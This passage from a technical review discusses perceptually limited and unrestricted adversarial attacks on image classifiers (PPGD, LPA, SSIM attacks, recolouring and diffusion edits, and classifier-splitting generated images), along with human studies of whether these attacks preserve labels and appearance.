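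Addepalli and colleagues also tested a smaller CIFAR-10 network without the mixed target and the LPIPS term. Clean accuracy fell from 80.2% to 77.2%, but accuracy under a gradient-based attack at 16/255 rose from 22.7% to 24.9%. If many of the attacked images have lost their original labels, the rise could partly reflect the network still predicting those labels when it should not. It could also reflect better resistance to attacks that preserve the label. People would have to label the attacked images to distinguish between these explanations.

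Neither the method nor its evaluation uses human labels. The method uses the network's own prediction on a strongly attacked image in place of a reference labeller's, even though the attack is meant to make that prediction wrong. The results are good evidence that the method trains more robust networks by the usual measures, but Addepalli and colleagues did not test whether the networks' predictions change when people's labels do.

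## Can an attack be built to keep the label and the appearance?

An attacker can limit how much an image changes on a measure that follows human vision more closely than pixel norms do, such as the LPIPS distance used in oracle-aligned training. An attacker can also drop the limit on pixel changes and recolour or redraw the picture in a way that should look natural. Researchers can also search among newly generated images and ask people afterwards what the images show.

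### Limiting the perceptual distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, define an LPIPS-limited attack as the following problem:

maximise max_{i≠y} ( zᵢ(x′) − z_y(x′) ) subject to ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε

zᵢ is the classifier's raw score for class i, so the quantity to maximise is positive when a wrong class outscores the original label y. The list φ(x) contains the LPIPS network's responses to the image x, scaled for the size of each layer. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the weights that LPIPS normally learns from human judgements. As in PGD, the label y is fixed, so only the limit on distance can stop the image's true class from changing.

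PGD's simple step and projection do not work with LPIPS, because the distance comes from a neural network. Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD), one of the paper's two attacks, therefore uses an approximation. A small pixel change δ changes the network's responses by about Jδ, where J contains the slope of each response with respect to each pixel value. If g is the gradient of the quantity to maximise, the best step of perceptual size η is

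δ* = η (JᵀJ)⁻¹g / ‖J(JᵀJ)⁻¹g‖₂

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, and both affect the classifier equally, but the LPIPS network is ten times as sensitive to the first. The formula then moves the second value 100 times as far as the first. For a 224 × 224 colour image, JᵀJ has more than 22 billion entries, so the program approximates the step without computing the whole matrix. If the step leaves the allowed region, a second approximation brings the image back.

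The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) replaces the strict limit with a penalty:

maximise max_{i≠y} ( zᵢ(x′) − z_y(x′) ) − λ · max( 0, ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ − ε )

The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows with distance outside it. The attack starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by ten whenever a round of steps ends outside the limit. If the image is still outside after five rounds, the attack projects it back.

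An attacker can use SSIM in the same way by requiring SSIM(x, x′) to stay above a minimum. Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, split SSIM into a term for brightness and a term for contrast and structure, and set a minimum for each. This is easier to optimise than a single minimum for their product. The program adjusts the image and the penalties together, raising a penalty while the image is below the corresponding minimum. Penalties discourage violations but don't rule them out. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a few successful adversarial images had an SSIM below 0.7, even though both minimums were set to 0.99.

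### Are these attacks better than norm-limited ones?

Hameed and György first attacked an MNIST network trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of 0.3. PGD with the same limit succeeded on 7% of images, while the SSIM attack succeeded on almost all of them. This comparison favours the SSIM attack, which had no limit on how much it changed each pixel and could turn a black pixel white.

A fairer comparison is with the elastic-net attack, which also has no fixed budget but penalises the ℓ1 and ℓ2 size of the change. On one handwritten 3, the elastic-net attack and a version of the SSIM attack made changes of almost identical size under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The elastic-net attack left the digit nearly unrecognisable (SSIM 0.39), while the SSIM attack left it easy to read (SSIM 0.58).

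On CIFAR-10, the SSIM attack's success rate against one robust model was up to 20 percentage points higher than the elastic-net attack's when only images with an SSIM of at least 0.9 counted. We would expect an advantage, since the SSIM attack is designed to keep SSIM high. Hameed and György were the only people who judged the images, and they found that some changes were visible even when SSIM was above 0.95.

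PGD also improved without any change to its steps. A 20-step attack produces 20 images, and the last is not necessarily the best. Choosing the image with the highest SSIM among those that fooled the classifier raised the success rate by about 6% to 11% when success required an SSIM of at least 0.8.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their attacks on people. Participants saw two pictures for one second each, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between, and said whether they were the same or different. The researchers tested PPGD, LPA and five other kinds of attack, each at three strengths, and collected about 14,000 answers. People called identical pictures "different" only 4.1% of the time.

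The researchers then chose limits at which people noticed the different attacks about equally often. The table shows how accurate four ImageNet classifiers were at the medium limits.

| Classifier's training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | PPGD | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.0% | 0.5% |
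| Adversarial, LPIPS | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 29.2% | 2.4% |

LPA fooled every classifier almost every time, including the one trained against LPIPS-limited attacks. It therefore causes many more errors than a norm-limited attack at a similar level of visibility. Training against LPIPS-limited attacks still helped with other kinds of change. The resulting classifier stayed correct on 32.5% of images whichever of five other attacks was used, including recolouring and small spatial distortions, compared with 12.3% for the classifier trained against ℓ2-limited attacks.

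In this study, an attack's average LPIPS distance also correlated strongly (0.94) with its share of "different" answers. This is compatible with the weak correlations in the SCOOTER study, which concern single images within one attack, rated by people who had not seen the original. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compared averages for attacks of very different strengths. A measure can be good for comparing the visibility of attacks but poor for comparing images within one attack.

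Participants in the same-or-different task did not say what the pictures showed. If they could not tell an altered picture from its original, the label almost certainly had not changed, but a "different" answer could mean that a frog had a faint stain or that it now looked like a deer. The researchers made each picture by attacking a classifier trained to resist that kind of attack, so label changes are a real possibility. A limit on perceptual change rules them out only if it is very small, because a measure that always separated images with different labels would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

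### Exploiting errors in the measure

Suppose 999 out of 1,000 images within a perceptual limit look close to the original. An image chosen at random from the 1,000 will almost certainly look close, but an attack chooses the image with the highest loss. A large visible change often raises the loss more than a small one, so the attack may well return the one image that looks different.

This happens because PPGD's formula makes the largest changes where the LPIPS network responds least. That is useful if people are also insensitive to those changes, but if people can see them, the attack produces a conspicuous change with a small LPIPS distance.

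*Demiguise Attack* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares versions of an attack that use different measures of distance from the original image. Each version minimises the sum of two terms, one that falls as the classifier gets closer to a mistake and one that grows with the distance. The version with SSIM left visible noise along all four edges of the picture, possibly because SSIM averages over small windows. If the windows are 11 by 11 pixels and stay inside the picture, a pixel near the centre belongs to 121 of them but a corner pixel to only one, so changing the corner affects the average much less. The version with LPIPS produced smoother patterns that resembled changes in lighting. Wang and colleagues call these patterns imperceptible, but that is their own judgement from looking at the pictures.

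LPIPS can also err in the other direction, by overstating small changes. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, searched for changes within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 that made LPIPS as large as possible. Nearly every ImageNet picture they tried reached a distance above 0.5, a level at which they expect people to see a difference. They treat these as false alarms because they consider changes this small nearly imperceptible. However, 0.05 is about 13/255, and most people in the bird experiment could detect attacks of 8/255 when looking for them. Some of the high distances may therefore reflect visible changes, even if the pictures still look similar to their originals.

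Ghazanfari and colleagues then trained a more robust version of LPIPS, called R-LPIPS, and used it to limit PPGD and LPA. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on LPIPS-limited attacks, switching the limit from LPIPS to R-LPIPS reduced accuracy from 26.6% to 4.3% under PPGD and from 9.8% to 0.2% under LPA. The limit was 0.5 for both measures, but it is probably looser for R-LPIPS, which gave much smaller distances than LPIPS to the pictures in the earlier search. The paper describes the resulting changes as invisible but reports no test with people, so we cannot tell how much of the extra success comes from a looser limit.

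### When should the attack stop?

An LPIPS-limited attack can move an image a larger LPIPS distance than a norm-based attack. In *Human Imperceptible Attacks and Applications to Improve Fairness*, Hua, Xu and colleagues (2021) attacked an ordinary ResNet-50. The average LPIPS distance was 0.082 for PPGD and 0.052 for LPA, but 0.008 for a version of PGD that took ℓ2 steps and stopped as soon as the classifier made a mistake. PGD also had the smallest distance of the three under DISTS, another learned measure.

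Stopping early probably explains most of this difference. PPGD and LPA maximize the error within their limit, so they can continue after the classifier's prediction has changed. Hua and colleagues' attack reached an average LPIPS distance of 0.007 when it stopped at the first mistake, but 0.045 when it continued until the wrong class led by a wide margin. As in the two-dimensional example, stopping at the first mistake makes the reference label less likely to change.

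The direction of a change still matters when its size is fixed. Hua and colleagues made two one-step attacks on MNIST digits, both with an ℓ2 length of 10. One followed the gradient, and the other corrected the gradient for its effect on SSIM, much as PPGD corrects for LPIPS. In the two examples they show, which are only illustrative, the corrected attack left each 1 looking like a 1, while the uncorrected attack made it unrecognisable and more like the digit the classifier predicted. For the larger photographs, they used automatic measures instead of raters because of the cost.

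### Recolouring and redrawing

"Unrestricted" attacks have no pixel budget. They rely on the idea that some large changes look natural, such as a wall in a different colour. Fazlija and colleagues tested six of them with SCOOTER, their protocol for rating how modified an image looks. Three attacks change colours:

- SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture but leaves its brightness value alone.
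- NCF recolours each region with colours that are common for that kind of region in a large set of photographs.
- cAdv gives altered colour hints to a network that colours in pictures.

The other three use diffusion models. DiffAttack and ACA convert the photograph into the model's internal representation, alter that representation and turn it back into a picture. DiffAttack also tries to preserve the layout by constraining the model's attention maps, which record how parts of the picture relate to one another. AdvPP draws images from a product of two probability distributions. One favours images that the classifier assigns to a chosen wrong label, and the other favours images similar in meaning to the original.

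All six attacks targeted a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255. Each attack was applied to 2,966 photographs, and 346 participants rated a sample of the successful images, along with real ones, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

| Attack | Success rate | Attacked images | Real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
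| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

None of the attacks was imperceptible by SCOOTER's standard. Even AdvPP's gap was more than five times the permitted 0.2 points. Newer methods were not always harder to spot, since SemAdv, the simplest attack, got a better average rating than all the others except AdvPP.

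Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success rate does not correlate with its imperceptibility. Across the six attacks, however, the rank correlation between success and rating is −0.83, which suggests a trade-off, although six attacks are too few to establish a general rule. NCF had the highest success rate and the worst rating, while AdvPP had the lowest success rate and the best rating. The ratings cover only images that fooled the classifier, about 240 for AdvPP and more than 2,700 for NCF, so AdvPP may have been rated better partly because its photographs needed little alteration.

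The changes were probably more visible because the classifier was robust. Fazlija and colleagues note that the effects were less pronounced in the pictures published with the colour attacks, and suggest that a robust network needs stronger alterations. The same attacks might look more natural against an ordinary network.

Automatic measures gave a very different ranking. The Fréchet distance compares the overall statistics of two collections of images, and a low value usually counts as a sign of realism. NCF had the lowest distance from the real photographs (147) and AdvPP the highest (1,865), the reverse of the human ratings. Sample size may contribute, because small collections tend to produce larger distances. In any case, a low Fréchet distance is not enough to show that people will accept an attack's images as real.

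### A visible edit can keep the label

A picture can keep its label even when people rate it "definitely modified". A lizard with unnatural red colouring is still a lizard if people can recognise it, and a classifier that labels it as anything else is wrong. NCF could therefore have a high label-preserving success rate despite its poor ratings, but that rate is unknown because participants did not name the objects.

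Colour changes are more likely to alter an image's correct label when the class depends on colour rather than shape. ImageNet has a class for Granny Smith apples, for example, and turning one red would probably change its correct label even if the result looked like an unedited photograph.

Redrawing can alter both the shape and the appearance. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's outputs as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with an abstract version of the main object. ACA still had the second-smallest gap between attacked and real images. People may be fairly willing to accept its outputs as photographs, but any that no longer resemble the original fail the requirement of visual closeness.

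### Generating images and asking for the label afterwards

Reznik and three colleagues avoided having to preserve a label by starting without one. They searched for images on which two robust classifiers disagreed, then asked people which classifier was right.

The images came from BigGAN, a network that generates pictures from a list of numbers. For each image, the researchers chose two classifiers, f and h, and gave each a different target class, A and B. The search minimised

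−log f(A | x) − log h(B | x)

This total is close to zero only if each classifier gives its own target a high probability. If f gives "lion" a probability of 0.9 and h gives "garbage truck" 0.8, the total is 0.33. If h gives "garbage truck" only 0.01, the total rises to 4.71. The search tried 22 candidates at a time and concentrated on the more successful ones, without using gradients. An earlier version of the method changed pixels directly and often produced unrecognisable pictures when both classifiers were robust. BigGAN kept the new pictures closer to recognisable objects.

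The researchers used eight classes, including "lion", "tailed frog" and "container ship", and four ImageNet classifiers trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of 4/255. They made three images for each combination of classifiers and classes, 1,008 in total. Sixty people took part, and ten of them judged each image, choosing between the two target classes without a time limit. The table shows how often each classifier agreed with people on the images designed to make it disagree with another classifier.

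| Classifier | Agreement with people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% | 47.3% to 55.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% | 46.7% to 54.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% | 45.3% to 53.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% | 44.5% to 52.4% |

Even when people said they were certain, the classifiers agreed with them only 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The low agreement does not come from people answering at random, because each person's answer matched the majority choice of the other nine people who saw the image 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

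The average of about 50% follows from the design. The two classifiers being compared always disagree and people have only two options, so every answer matches exactly one of them. A single classifier could still have done much better than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the four classifiers, that classifier agreed with 85.5% to 87.9% of the simulated answers. With real people, none of the four matched the answers clearly better than the others, but this doesn't mean that robust classifiers perform at chance on ordinary photographs.

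In this method, people label the finished image, as the error-region definition requires, so there is no need to assume that the alteration preserved the original label. If people choose "lion" and a classifier outputs "garbage truck", the classifier is wrong under that definition.

The standard would be stronger if people had named the objects themselves. Reznik and colleagues report that some of the shapes were ambiguous or hard to describe. Ten people might all find a strange shape more like a lion than a garbage truck, even if none of them would call it a lion. The method also cannot test visual closeness, because the image has no original to resemble, so the errors it finds are not feasible adversarial examples.

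### Do robust models see as people do?

Other experiments gave this idea some support. Attacks on robust models can add features that people recognise, and Gaziv and colleagues often used them to make an image of one animal look like another. Reznik and colleagues describe earlier work in which people saw images designed to make a robust model and an ordinary one disagree, and tended to agree with the robust model.

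A robust model can therefore classify images more like people do than an ordinary model does, and still classify quite differently from them. Adversarial training directly controls the model's answers only near the training photographs, in this case within 4/255, and BigGAN's images can lie far outside that range.

Each of the four classifiers did better on images designed to make two of the others disagree, agreeing with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Many of the errors were therefore specific to the classifiers the search had targeted, but even classifiers it had not targeted matched people less well than other people did. Among 17 further robust models, Reznik and colleagues found no significant relation between accuracy under attack and agreement with people, but with so few models they could have missed a moderate one.

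### What is left for people to check

| Method | What the method controls | What people still need to judge |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS or SSIM limit | The distance under that measure, if the attack enforces the limit strictly | The label and the similarity to the original |
| Recolouring or redrawing | The kind of edit, such as a change of hue with brightness left alone | The label, the similarity to the original and, if the attacker must avoid suspicion, the realism |
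| Generating images that split two classifiers | That the classifiers disagree | The label, preferably by naming the object; similarity does not apply |

An attacker could combine these methods by setting a perceptual limit, stopping at the model's first mistake and showing the finished image to raters. The raters would name the object before seeing the original, then compare the two pictures. They would judge only finished images, not every step of the search. Laidlaw and colleagues asked people whether they could see a difference, SCOOTER asked how modified a picture looked, and Reznik and colleagues asked people to choose between two labels. None of these studies asked people both to name the object in an attacked image and to rate the image's similarity to the original, so none can give a feasible success rate.
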